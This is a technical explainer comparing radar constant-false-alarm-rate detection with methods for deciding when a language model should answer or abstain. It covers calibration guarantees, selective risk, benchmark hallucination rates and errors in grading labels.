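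With the same two bell curves, an α of 10% puts the threshold at 1.28 and gives a detection rate of 76%. An α of 1% moves the threshold to 2.33 and cuts the detection rate to 37%.

A fixed false-alarm rate suits radar partly because almost every cell is empty. A radar that scans a million cells with a false-alarm rate of one in a million produces about one false alarm per scan, whether there are three aircraft in the sky or thirty, because the number of empty cells hardly changes. For a language model, by contrast, 20% of draft answers might be wrong in one subject and 60% in another.

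### The same false-alarm rate with different risks

Suppose a system gives 75% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones in both subjects. Here are the results for 1,000 questions in each.

| | Base rate 0.8 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong answers given | 20 | 60 |
| Answer rate | 62% | 36% |
| Selective risk | 3.2% | 16.7% |

An answer in the harder subject is about five times as likely to be wrong, although neither P_D nor P_FA has changed. Keeping selective risk at 3.2% in that subject would require a much stricter threshold. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, P_D would fall from 75% to about 30%, and the system would answer only about 13% of the questions.

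Under the Bayes rule, a fixed false-alarm rate implies a different cost ratio at each base rate. For the two bell curves above, a false-alarm rate of 10% puts the threshold at Λ = 1.76. At a base rate of 0.8, that threshold is optimal if a wrong answer is seven times as bad as a right answer is good. At a base rate of 0.4, it is optimal if a wrong answer is only 1.2 times as bad. An operator who uses the same false-alarm rate for every subject in effect treats errors as less serious in the subjects where the model makes more of them.

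Users would want selective risk held constant, because it is the chance that an answer they receive is wrong. They would also want it held constant for questions like their own, since an average of 5% might combine 2% in geography with 20% in tax law.

The complaints and damages claims that operators face depend on how many wrong answers are given, so operators would want to limit wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. That share is 2% in the easier subject above and 6% in the harder one. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds to keep this share at or below 10% for models that translate questions into database queries. When two database experts marked the output of two of the models, the shares were 20.0% and 17.2%. The automatic marking used to set the thresholds had passed many queries that the experts judged wrong, so the choice of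 marker mattered about as much as the choice of target.

The best target for regulators is probably selective risk within each subject, along with a minimum detection rate. Without the minimum, a company could comply by answering almost nothing, and if risk were averaged across subjects, it could lower the average by attracting easy questions. Attracting easy questions does less to improve the false-alarm rate, which is calculated only from questions where the draft answer is wrong. The false-alarm rate is therefore useful for comparing models, but the public can't use it to judge how far to trust an answer.

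### The least abstention that any score allows

A target for selective risk also limits how many questions a system can answer, however good its score. Let m be the share of questions that the model would get wrong if it answered all of them, a the permitted selective risk, and A the answer rate. The wrong answers it gives make up at most a · A of all questions. The wrong answers it withholds make up at most 1 − A, since that is everything it withholds. Together they account for all the errors, so

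m ≤ a · A + (1 − A)

and solving for the abstention rate gives

1 − A ≥ (m − a)/(1 − a)

If 30% of draft answers are wrong (m = 0.30) and at most 5% of the answers given may be wrong (a = 0.05), the system must abstain on at least 26% of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, 300 draft answers are wrong. With a score that perfectly separated right from wrong answers, the system could withhold 263 of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. It would then give 737 answers, of which 37, or 5%, would be wrong.

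Kotte proves a slightly more general version that allows for partly wrong answers. The bound is mainly useful as a check before setting a threshold. For a permitted risk of 10%, Kotte's minimum is 38% abstention on TriviaQA, where the models got 44% of questions wrong on average, and 78% on Natural Questions, where they got 80% wrong. An operator who can't accept that much abstention needs a more accurate model or a higher permitted risk, because a better confidence score can't lower the minimum.

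Real scores need more abstention than the minimum, because some right answers score lower than some wrong ones. The extra amount can be very large. For m = 0.30 and a = 0.05, with scores that follow bell curves of equal width, the figures are:

| Score | AUC | Abstention needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 26% |
| d′ = 2 | 0.92 | 45% |
| d′ = 1 | 0.76 | 91% |

An AUC of 0.76 is within the range reported for current models in the previous section. At that AUC, a system with a 5% target would answer fewer than one question in ten.

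### Telling a model what errors cost

An operator can set the threshold in software, or can tell the model how each outcome is scored and let it decide whether to answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach. Its prompts state the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", but the points are not used in training. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers then made it guess. The guesses show roughly how many of the withheld answers would have been right, so we can calculate detection and false-alarm rates directly. However, a forced guess may differ from the answer the model originally withheld.

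If a right answer earns α points (not the false-alarm limit above), a wrong one loses β and abstaining earns γ, a model that maximises its expected points should answer when

p > (β + γ)/(α + β)

The table compares this ideal threshold with GPT-5 mini's behaviour on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Ideal threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Selective risk |
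|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 90% | 52% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 94% | 60% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 91% | 53% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 68% | 22% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when it was almost certain, but had almost no effect. Rewarding abstention had a much larger effect. But at 40 points for "I don't know", even a certain answer isn't worth giving, and the model still gave about two-thirds of its right answers and more than a fifth of its wrong ones. It seems to respond to a reward for abstaining without calculating when abstaining would score higher.

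The full method adds five short principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Combined with the points from the first row, these principles lowered GPT-5 mini's detection rate to 81% and its false-alarm rate to 36%. Its selective risk was 35.5%, compared with 53.3% without special instructions. Just telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced selective risk further, to 22.0%, but lowered the detection rate to 47%. The same instruction made the much smaller Llama-3-8B abstain on 99.8% of questions.

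Zong and colleagues also compared their prompts with a threshold on the model's stated confidence, set to give the same answer rate. They measured success by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and report that the prompts scored 28.7% higher on average across three models. Most of this gain came from Llama, which improved by 78%. GPT-5 mini did 8% worse with the prompt than with the threshold, which is also easier to adjust to a given cost.

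### The threshold inside the model

A model that handles announced costs poorly may still have a threshold of its own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested for one on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options. The researchers first made GPT-4o answer every question and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

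The earlier confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Under the Bayes rule, this corresponds to treating the harm of a wrong answer as 3.3 times the benefit of a right one. The figure partly reflects the prompt, which recommended caution and falsely suggested that some questions might have no correct option.

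Abstaining improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly. The model got 36.3% of the questions wrong when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and still got 30.9% of the rest wrong. A confidence score that ranked every wrong answer below every right one would have achieved the same error rate on the questions it answered by abstaining on only about 8%. If we assume the model would still have got 36.3% wrong had it answered everything, it answered about 47% of the questions it would have got right (the detection rate) and about 37% of those it would have got wrong (the false-alarm rate). Its decisions to abstain therefore separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly.

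To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed confidence directly in another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's internal activity over 25 questions where it was confident and over 25 where it was not, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions lowered the abstention rate from 28.2% to 7.0%, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. In a statistical analysis, a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the answers accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

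This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention and that researchers can manipulate it. It is less clear that this is purely confidence in the answer. The researchers defined a confident question as one where the best answer's probability was well above that of the abstention option, so the difference they added may also contain a general inclination to abstain. Accuracy among the answered questions also depended little on the intervention, falling from 59.2% to 53.7% as the answer rate rose from 33.5% to 93%.

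When the prompt stated a confidence threshold, GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but followed it only loosely. When its measured confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a stated threshold of 46%. Gemma ignored the original instruction almost completely and needed a reworded one. Of the four models tested, only DeepSeek weighted its own confidence and the stated threshold roughly equally. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement, because the researchers' rescaled probability may not match the model's internal confidence.

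Both sets of experiments suggest that an instruction can make a model more or less cautious but can't reliably set the threshold at a chosen value. An operator who needs a particular error rate still has to measure it.

### How often current models answer wrongly

Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers show where developers have set this trade-off in practice. AA-Omniscience subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By the time of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the best score on the leaderboard was 33 and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%.

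Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon still scored 54, and Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%. The hallucination rate is a little lower than P_FA because it divides wrong answers by all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions on questions the model would have answered correctly.

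A low hallucination rate can also come from a model that rarely answers. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Developers' figures can change, too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later that day. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%.

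The published v1.1 scores let us work out how two of the leading models divide their responses. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% and gave no full answer to about 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59%, wrong on about 5% and gave no full answer to about 37%. Selective risk, the share of full answers that were wrong, was about 24% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Carbon.

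The better model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, Fable 5.1 scores higher only when the penalty is below about 0.54 points, which corresponds to t = 0.35. With a penalty of 3 points, which corresponds to t = 0.75, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. An operator might narrow the gap by withholding Fable 5.1's least confident answers, if its confidence score separates wrong answers from right ones well enough.

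## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A radar engineer can set a threshold by pointing the antenna at empty sky, recording the noise, and picking a level that the noise exceeds only as often as the design allows. If the noise follows a bell curve, the engineer needs only its average and standard deviation. For example, a false-alarm rate of one in a million puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average. The threshold stays valid as long as the noise keeps the same distribution.

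For a language model, the equivalent of radar noise is the confidence scores of wrong drafts, which an operator collects by asking questions with known answers. The operator can set a reliable threshold by ranking these scores, which gives a provable limit on the false-alarm rate whatever the shape of their distribution. An average and a standard deviation won't give a reliable threshold because the scores don't follow a known curve.

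### A threshold from ranked scores

*FACTTEST* (Nie, Hou et al., 2025) treats the decision to answer as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model's answer is wrong, and the system gives the answer only if the answer's score is high enough to reject that hypothesis. A false alarm, which is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, therefore means giving a wrong answer. This is the Neyman-Pearson rule with a threshold estimated from examples.

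The operator chooses two numbers. One is α, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The other is δ, the acceptable chance that an unlucky calibration set produces a threshold that breaks this limit. The procedure, called FactTest, then has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in the calibration set and mark its answers.
2. Keep only the wrong answers, and call their number n.
3. Sort their scores from lowest to highest: T₁ ≤ T₂ ≤ … ≤ Tₙ.
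4. Use Tₖ as the threshold, where k is the smallest rank for which v(k) ≤ δ.

The function v(k) is a sum of binomial probabilities:

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n

Let Q be the unknown score that exactly a share α of all wrong answers would exceed. The threshold Tₖ is too low only if it falls below Q, which requires at least k of the n wrong answers to score below Q. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so v(k) is the probability of a bad threshold. Tied scores can only make this probability smaller. The argument doesn't depend on how good the score is, so the threshold is valid even for a useless score.

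With 200 wrong answers and both α and δ at 5%, k is 196, so four of the wrong answers, or 2%, score above the threshold. Setting the threshold at the 190th score would leave exactly 5% of the wrong answers above it, but the true false-alarm rate would exceed 5% in 58% of calibrations. The safety margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 wrong answers, 38 of them, or 3.8%, can score above the threshold.

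### How many wrong answers it takes

The strictest threshold the data can offer is the highest score of any wrong answer. In that case k = n and the sum has only one term, so the condition becomes

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, 58 wrong answers fall just short (0.95^58 is 5.1%) and 59 are enough (4.8%). A 1% limit needs 299. With fewer, FactTest sets the threshold to infinity and the system never answers. Since the operator has to find these errors by marking answers, an accurate model takes longer to calibrate:

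| False-alarm limit | Wrong answers needed | Questions to mark if the model gets 80% right | Questions to mark if it gets 98% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,500 | about 15,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 15 million | 150 million |

The last row is an ordinary specification for a radar. A radar that scans a million cells collects three million noise readings in three sweeps of an empty sky, and nobody has to label them. Engineers also have a physical model of receiver noise, which lets them extrapolate to rates they have never observed. Without a comparable model of the scores of wrong answers, an operator can't justify a limit much below one divided by the number of wrong answers collected, and the lowest limit most labelled question sets can support is about 1% to 10%.

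### Guarantees on average

Conformal methods use the same ranks but often make a weaker promise. Suppose a new answer has score x. Its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers scoring x or higher) / (n + 1)

and the system gives the answer if p ≤ α. If the new answer is wrong, it joins n other wrong answers and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top share α is at most α. A 5% limit now needs only 19 wrong answers, because being first among 20 has a probability of 5%.

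That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. If the threshold is the highest of 19 scores, the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for 38% of those sets (0.95^19), and an operator who calibrates once can't tell whether their set is one of them. Using the highest of 59 scores instead reduces that risk to below 5%, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not only on average.

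The claim that a new wrong answer is equally likely to take any place depends on exchangeability. Random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ are exchangeable if no reordering changes their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes which cards remain.

Every guarantee in this section requires exchangeability or the stronger condition that FactTest assumes, independent draws from one distribution. Without exchangeability, the ranking of earlier scores doesn't limit how often a new wrong answer scores higher than all the earlier wrong answers. This could happen every time if users turn to a subject where the model is confidently mistaken. Even with exchangeability, the guarantees cover only the whole mix of questions, not each subject within it.

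### What FactTest achieved

Nie and colleagues tested FactTest on two sets of factual questions, ParaRel and HotpotQA, and on two sets where the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, WiCE and FEVER. They mainly used open models from 2023 with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The scores were three kinds of entropy, including semantic entropy, computed from 5, 10 or 15 sampled answers.

With α at 5%, the measured false-alarm rate was within the limit in 68 of 78 combinations of model, score and question set. The highest rate was 6.9%, or about 18 of 260 wrong answers. Some overshoot is compatible with the theory, because the guarantee allows a share δ of calibrations to fail and the rates were measured on finite test sets. But the paper gives no value of δ for these experiments, so we can't say how many overshoots to expect.

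On ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B was right on 36.7% of all questions. With semantic entropy as the score, 67.3% of the answers it gave were right, but the system withheld 85% of its right answers. With a correctness probe instead, the system withheld only 35% of its right answers, and 85.1% of the answers it gave were right. Both versions kept roughly to the same false-alarm limit, so nearly all the benefit of the probe was a higher detection rate.

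A low false-alarm rate can also coincide with lower accuracy on the claims a model answers. OpenLLaMA-7B judged 73.0% of all WiCE claims correctly, but when a simple entropy score decided which claims it answered, it was right on only 47% to 56% of them. The system gave a small share of the wrong answers, as guaranteed, but an even smaller share of the right ones.

A tighter limit makes the model answer fewer questions, even when the score works well. For OpenLLaMA-3B with extra training on ParaRel, lowering α from 15% to 5% raised accuracy on the answered questions from 89.9% to 94.3% but cut the answer rate from 46% to 17%. The score can also come from a different model. Nie and colleagues used a small open model's uncertainty to decide when GPT-4o should answer, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 82.8% with a false-alarm rate of 8%, below the 10% limit.

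FactTest has an extension for covariate shift, in which the mix of questions and answers changes but the probability that any particular answer is right does not. For each wrong calibration answer, the operator estimates w, the ratio of how common such cases are in the new mix to how common they were in the old one. If w never exceeds B, the operator keeps each case with probability w/B. The kept cases follow the new distribution, and the ranked threshold works as before. On average only one case in B is kept, so with B = 5, a set of 300 wrong answers shrinks to about 60, barely enough for a 5% limit.

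In the experiment, the new questions came from 16 subject areas of ParaRel that the calibration set didn't cover. The false-alarm rate again followed the chosen limit. However, the researchers used 1,000 labelled questions from the new areas to help estimate the ratios. If the model got even 10% of those wrong, they contained 100 errors, enough to set a 5% threshold directly. The proof also assumes the ratios are known exactly, but the researchers estimated them from word frequencies.

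### Bounding selective risk

FactTest doesn't bound selective risk, which also depends on the base rate. Bounding it requires right and wrong answers together to be exchangeable with future ones, in their proportions as well as their scores.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests candidate thresholds on the calibration set. For each threshold, it counts the answers the system would give, m, and how many of them are wrong, w. The observed error rate w/m may be low by luck, so COIN calculates a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the largest true error rate at which w or fewer errors in m answers would still have a probability of at least δ. A threshold passes if this bound is no higher than the permitted selective risk a, and COIN uses the passing threshold that gives the most answers. Assuming independent draws, the true selective risk is then at most a with probability 1 − δ over calibration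 sets.

The arithmetic is the same as FactTest's. For a 5% target error rate at 95% confidence, a threshold passes if it lets through 59 answers with no errors, or 200 with at most four. But the operator here counts answers given rather than errors, so an accurate model makes calibration easier.

COIN's selective risk, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed below the target with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA, with a 15% target, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, compared with 49% for an earlier method, conformal alignment.

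Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler bound, Hoeffding's inequality, and report that it often retained more right answers on CommonsenseQA. That can't be a real gain, because Hoeffding's bound is never tighter than Clopper-Pearson's. For a 5% target, it requires 600 answers without an error, compared with 59 for Clopper-Pearson. The higher retention probably comes from the scoring, which counted retention as zero in any trial where the measured risk exceeded the target and so favoured the more cautious bound.

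*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) allows for answers that are partly wrong, such as a radiology report with one mistaken finding. Each answer has a risk L between 0 and 1. The paper's method, SCoRE, uses the calibration data to compute an e-value E for each new question. An e-value is never negative, and the product E · L averages at most 1, so a large e-value is evidence that the risk is small. The system answers when E ≥ 1/a. Whenever it answers, a · E is at least 1, so L is at most a · E · L, which averages at most a over all questions.

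When answers are simply right or wrong, the rule reduces to a count. The system answers if

(1 + number of wrong calibration answers with the same or a higher score) / (N + 1) ≤ a

where N is the number of all calibration questions, including those the model got right. With 999 questions and a 5% target, the system gives an answer if no more than 49 known errors scored as high. This is a conformal p-value with a different denominator, so it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, not the false-alarm rate.

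To control selective risk, SCoRE processes questions in batches. It can answer τ questions from a batch of M if each has an e-value of at least M/(aτ), where a is the target risk, and it chooses the largest τ that meets this condition. In a batch of 100 with a 5% target, answering 20 questions requires each to have an e-value of at least 100, while answering 50 requires only 40. The guarantee requires only exchangeability and holds for calibration sets of any size, but it limits risk only on average, and a batch with no answers counts as zero risk. A system that answers nothing in half its batches could therefore have a selective risk of 10% in the others and still meet a 5% target.

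Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, let the operator fix the answer rate, which requires no labels, and then use labels to bound how often the given answers are right. Suppose the model gets 700 of 1,000 calibration questions right, and a threshold set for a 50% answer rate lets through 501 answers, of which 480 are right. A new right answer then passes the threshold with a probability of at least 480/701. Bayes' theorem turns this into a lower bound on accuracy:

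(480/701) · (700/1,000) / (0.5 + 1/1,001) = 95.7%

Accuracy in the calibration set was 480/501, or 95.8%, so the bound has almost no safety margin. The proof also treats the calibration accuracy of 70% as the model's exact base rate. Exchangeability only ensures that the two match on average, so the bound may not hold for a single calibration set.

The paper's confidence score is probably its more useful contribution. It measures how strongly the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal state, and whether they push it towards states typical of right answers. With Gemma-3-4B, the score's AUC on six question sets ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for token probability. Building the score took 80% of the data, and the rest was split equally between calibration and testing. On average, 75.0% of the answers the model gave were right.

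Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use a running total to set the threshold. With a 15% target, every wrong answer adds 0.85 and every right answer subtracts 0.15, so the total is zero or less exactly when selective risk is within the target. The method works down from the most confident answer and sets the threshold where the total would rise too high. The standard proof for conformal risk control needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold is lowered, such as the share of all questions answered wrongly. The running total can move either way, so the guarantee holds only on average and only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

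Lin and Dong compared several methods over 100 random splits. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on medical multiple-choice questions with a 15% target:

| Method | Selective risk | Answer rate | Splits over the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the target on the calibration set, no margin | 16.4% | 66.5% | 65% |
| Lin and Dong | 13.7% | 62.1% | 7% |
| Clopper-Pearson bound, as in COIN | 11.6% | 54.9% | 1% |
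| Hoeffding bound | 10.2% | 48.6% | 0% |

The first row shows the result of tuning a threshold until the results look acceptable, which exceeds the target error rate about two times in three. Lin and Dong's method answers 7 percentage points more questions than the Clopper-Pearson bound but exceeds the target more often. It is less dependable with small calibration sets. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, it exceeded the target in 26% of splits with 100 calibration questions and 12% with 1,500.

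As written, both papers' rules accept a threshold only if every stricter one also passes, starting from the most confident answer. But a single right answer gives COIN an upper bound of 95% on the error rate, and in Lin and Dong's method it subtracts only 0.15 when the rule requires about 0.85. So neither system would ever answer unless several top scores were tied. The experiments presumably skipped this condition at the start.

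COIN's guarantee holds if the operator fixes a starting threshold in advance, tests thresholds in order from there, and stops testing at the first one that fails. If the operator instead picks the loosest threshold that passes, many thresholds have had a chance to pass by luck, and the stated confidence no longer applies.

The methods promise the following:

| Method | What it limits | Kind of guarantee |
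|---|---|---|
| FactTest | False-alarm rate | High probability |
| COIN | Selective risk | High probability |
| SCoRE, single question | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | On average |
| SCoRE, batch | Selective risk, with empty batches counted as zero | On average |
| Xu and colleagues | Answer rate, and accuracy of the given answers | On average |
| Lin and Dong | Selective risk | On average, as the calibration set grows |

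### Errors in the labels

All these proofs assume that the calibration answers were marked correctly, and the two kinds of marking error have opposite effects. In the earlier example, four of 200 wrong answers were above the threshold. If the marker had passed another 20 wrong answers as right, and all 20 were above the threshold, the true figure would be 24 of 220, or 11%, although the operator would believe it was below 5%. If the marker had instead failed ten right answers with very high scores, they would have pushed the threshold above every genuine error, and the system would withhold many right answers unnecessarily.

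Liu and colleagues measured this problem in their study of database queries. A program usually grades these by running the model's query and a reference query on the same database and passing the answer if the results match. This test is lenient because queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence. The researchers found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries gave identical results on the benchmark's own database. Only three of those pairs still matched on a larger suite of databases built to expose such coincidences.

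In the main experiment, four models each wrote 50 queries per question for 508 questions. The confidence score was the share of queries in the largest group with matching results. The researchers used half the questions to set the threshold for their 10% limit and the other half to check it. With the single database as the test of correctness, the models gave wrong answers to between 9.5% and 10.0% of all questions, as the theory predicts. The range was 13.0% to 20.0% with the suite.

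The two database experts judged 1,028 answers without seeing either program's marks. They agreed on whether the answer was right in 97.9% of cases. The programs' figures below are averages over three runs, and the experts' figures come from a single run.

| Model | Single database | Suite of databases | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 17.2% |

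The stricter program was too lenient for one model and too harsh for the other. The experts called 17.7% of the answers it accepted from XiYan-32B wrong, and 15.1% of those from Kwai-32B. They called only about 37% of the answers it rejected wrong. The benchmark was partly at fault. One question asks for the mobile number of a student named Timmothy Ward, but the reference query searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, so a model that returns the right number is marked wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions have a defective reference query.

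Better labels still helped. When the researchers used the suite both to build the confidence score and to set the threshold, the share of questions Kwai-32B answered fell by 17 percentage points, and its share of wrong answers fell by every standard, including the experts'. Labels can also mislead an operator who is choosing between scores. In all 16 comparisons, a score based on matching query results looked better when the same databases were used to build it and to mark the answers.

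Expert marking is expensive, but at 80% accuracy, a 5% false-alarm limit requires about 300 marked answers, less than a third of the number the two experts judged here.

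## How radar holds its false-alarm rate constant when the noise changes

The noise in a working radar rarely keeps the distribution an engineer recorded to set the threshold. Receiver noise drifts with temperature. Rain, waves, hills and buildings return unwanted echoes, called clutter, whose strength varies from place to place. Many radars therefore recompute the threshold for every cell from the readings around it, to hold the false-alarm rate steady as the noise rises and falls. Engineers call this constant false-alarm-rate detection, or CFAR.

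### A fixed threshold in changing noise

A typical receiver splits each echo into two components, a quarter of a cycle apart, and adds their squares to get the echo's power. If noise makes both components follow bell curves around zero, its power follows an exponential distribution. The probability that noise alone exceeds a threshold T is then

P_FA = exp(−T/μ)

where μ is the average noise power. A false-alarm rate of one in a million requires a threshold of 13.8μ. If the noise power doubles and the threshold stays put, the exponent halves and the rate becomes the square root of what it was, one in a thousand. A radar that scans a million cells would go from one false alarm per scan to a thousand.

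The same doubling raises the false-alarm rate by a larger factor when the radar is designed for a lower rate. Finn and Johnson (1968), in *Adaptive Detection Mode with Threshold Control as a Function of Spatially Sampled Clutter-Level Estimates*, start from a rate of one in 100 million, which the doubling multiplies by 10,000. They point out that this increase would typically produce more detections than the radar could process.

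The effect is milder, but still large, when the receiver compares a single normally distributed component with the threshold. In an example from MathWorks' *Constant False-Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detectors*, a threshold of 3.09 standard deviations gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and doubling the noise variance raises it to 1.44%. Doubling the variance is an increase of 3.01 decibels (dB, a logarithmic unit for power ratios), not the 6.02 dB that MathWorks gives. An increase of 6.02 dB would quadruple the variance and raise the rate to about 6%.

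A fixed threshold also makes the radar miss targets it could detect when the noise drops. Suppose a target's echo fluctuates as the target moves, with an average power 20 times that of the noise. With the threshold at 13.8μ, the radar detects the target 52% of the time. If the noise then halves and the threshold stays fixed, the detection rate is still about 51%. Lowering the threshold in proportion to the noise would raise it to 71% with no more false alarms than before.

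### Averaging the neighbouring cells

Before Finn and Johnson's paper, a typical CFAR system sampled the receiver during the radar's dead time, when no useful echoes were due, and scaled the threshold to that noise. This corrected for drift in the receiver but not for clutter, which is present only when echoes come back. Finn and Johnson instead sampled the cells surrounding the one being tested, assuming that the same clutter covers them all.

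Their method, cell-averaging CFAR, now works like this:

1. Pick a cell to test, the cell under test.
2. Skip a few guard cells on either side, because a target's echo can spill into them.
3. Average the power in the N reference cells beyond the guard cells.
4. Declare a target if the power in the cell under test exceeds k times that average.

The radar then repeats the procedure for the next cell. According to TU Berlin's *CFAR Detection*, car radars typically use 16 reference cells and two to four guard cells. Their target false-alarm rate is about one in 10,000, or roughly one false alarm per complete picture of 10,000 cells.

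The multiplier k depends only on the number of reference cells and the chosen false-alarm rate:

k = N · (P_FA^(−1/N) − 1)

With 20 reference cells and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the multiplier k is 8.25. If the reference cells average 3 units of power, the threshold is 24.75. If the noise doubles in every cell, the threshold also doubles.

### Why the noise power cancels

Let Y be the power in the cell under test and Z the average power in the reference cells. The radar reports a target when Y > kZ, where k is a fixed multiplier. When there is no target, all the readings come from the same exponential distribution with an unknown mean μ. Dividing both sides of the comparison by μ doesn't change its result, and the distributions of Y/μ and Z/μ don't involve μ, so the probability of a false alarm doesn't depend on μ.

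The derivation of k, which Purdue University's *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection* sets out in full, starts from a given value of Z. Noise exceeds kZ with probability exp(−kZ/μ). Since Z is the sum of the reference readings divided by N, this probability is a product of N factors, one for each reference cell:

exp(−(k/N) · Xᵢ/μ)

Each Xᵢ/μ is an exponential variable with an average of 1. For such a variable U, the average of exp(−sU) is 1/(1 + s). The readings are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

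P_FA = (1 + k/N)^(−N)

Solving for k gives the formula above.

CFAR holds only the false-alarm rate constant. When the noise rises, the threshold rises with it, and the detector misses more weak targets. The 20-cell detector above has a 48% chance of detecting a fluctuating target whose average power is ten times that of the noise. If the noise power doubles, that chance drops to 26%.

### The cost of estimating the noise

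If the noise power were known exactly, a multiplier of 6.91 would give a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. When the radar instead estimates the noise power from an average of 20 cells, the same multiplier gives 0.26%. The rate rises because the average is typically off by about 22%, and underestimates add more false alarms than overestimates remove. An estimate that is 22% too low raises the rate from 0.1% to nearly 0.5%, while one that is 22% too high can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

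Raising the multiplier to 8.25 brings the rate back to 0.1% but loses some targets. The fluctuating target with ten times the power of the noise would have had a 53% chance of detection with known noise, compared with 48% here. The cost grows quickly when there are few reference cells or the false-alarm rate is very low:

| Reference cells | k for a rate of 0.1% | k for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
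| 4 | 18.5 | 122.5 |
| 10 | 9.95 | 29.8 |
| 20 | 8.25 | 19.9 |
| 40 | 7.54 | 16.5 |
| 100 | 7.15 | 14.8 |
| Noise known exactly | 6.91 | 13.8 |

When a detector has to estimate the noise level from reference cells, a target needs a stronger signal for the same chance of detection. Engineers call the extra signal strength the CFAR loss. Finn and Johnson found that it was typically below 1 dB (26% more power) with 30 reference cells, and that with 100 cells the detector performed almost as well as one given the true noise level. TU Berlin credits Gandhi and Kassam (1988) with tables of the loss.

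A longer row of reference cells is more likely to include different clutter or another target, so the table alone doesn't justify using as many cells as possible.

### The edge of a rainstorm

Suppose the cell under test is just inside a rainstorm, and half of the 20 reference cells lie outside it, where the noise power is only a tenth as high. The average is then too low for the cell under test. A reference cell with a fraction f of that cell's noise power contributes a factor of 1/(1 + f · k/N) to the false-alarm rate, so

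P_FA = (1 + 0.4125)^(−10) · (1 + 0.04125)^(−10) = 0.0316 · 0.667 = 0.021

The radar now gives 21 times as many false alarms as intended, but a fixed threshold set for the clear air would give a false alarm in half of the rainy cells. The ten reference cells inside the storm keep the rate from going above 3.2%, even if the air outside returns no noise. Finn and Johnson worked out a similar case for a design rate of one in 100 million. A doubling of the noise halfway along the reference cells raised the false-alarm rate less than 40-fold, compared with 10,000-fold for a fixed threshold.

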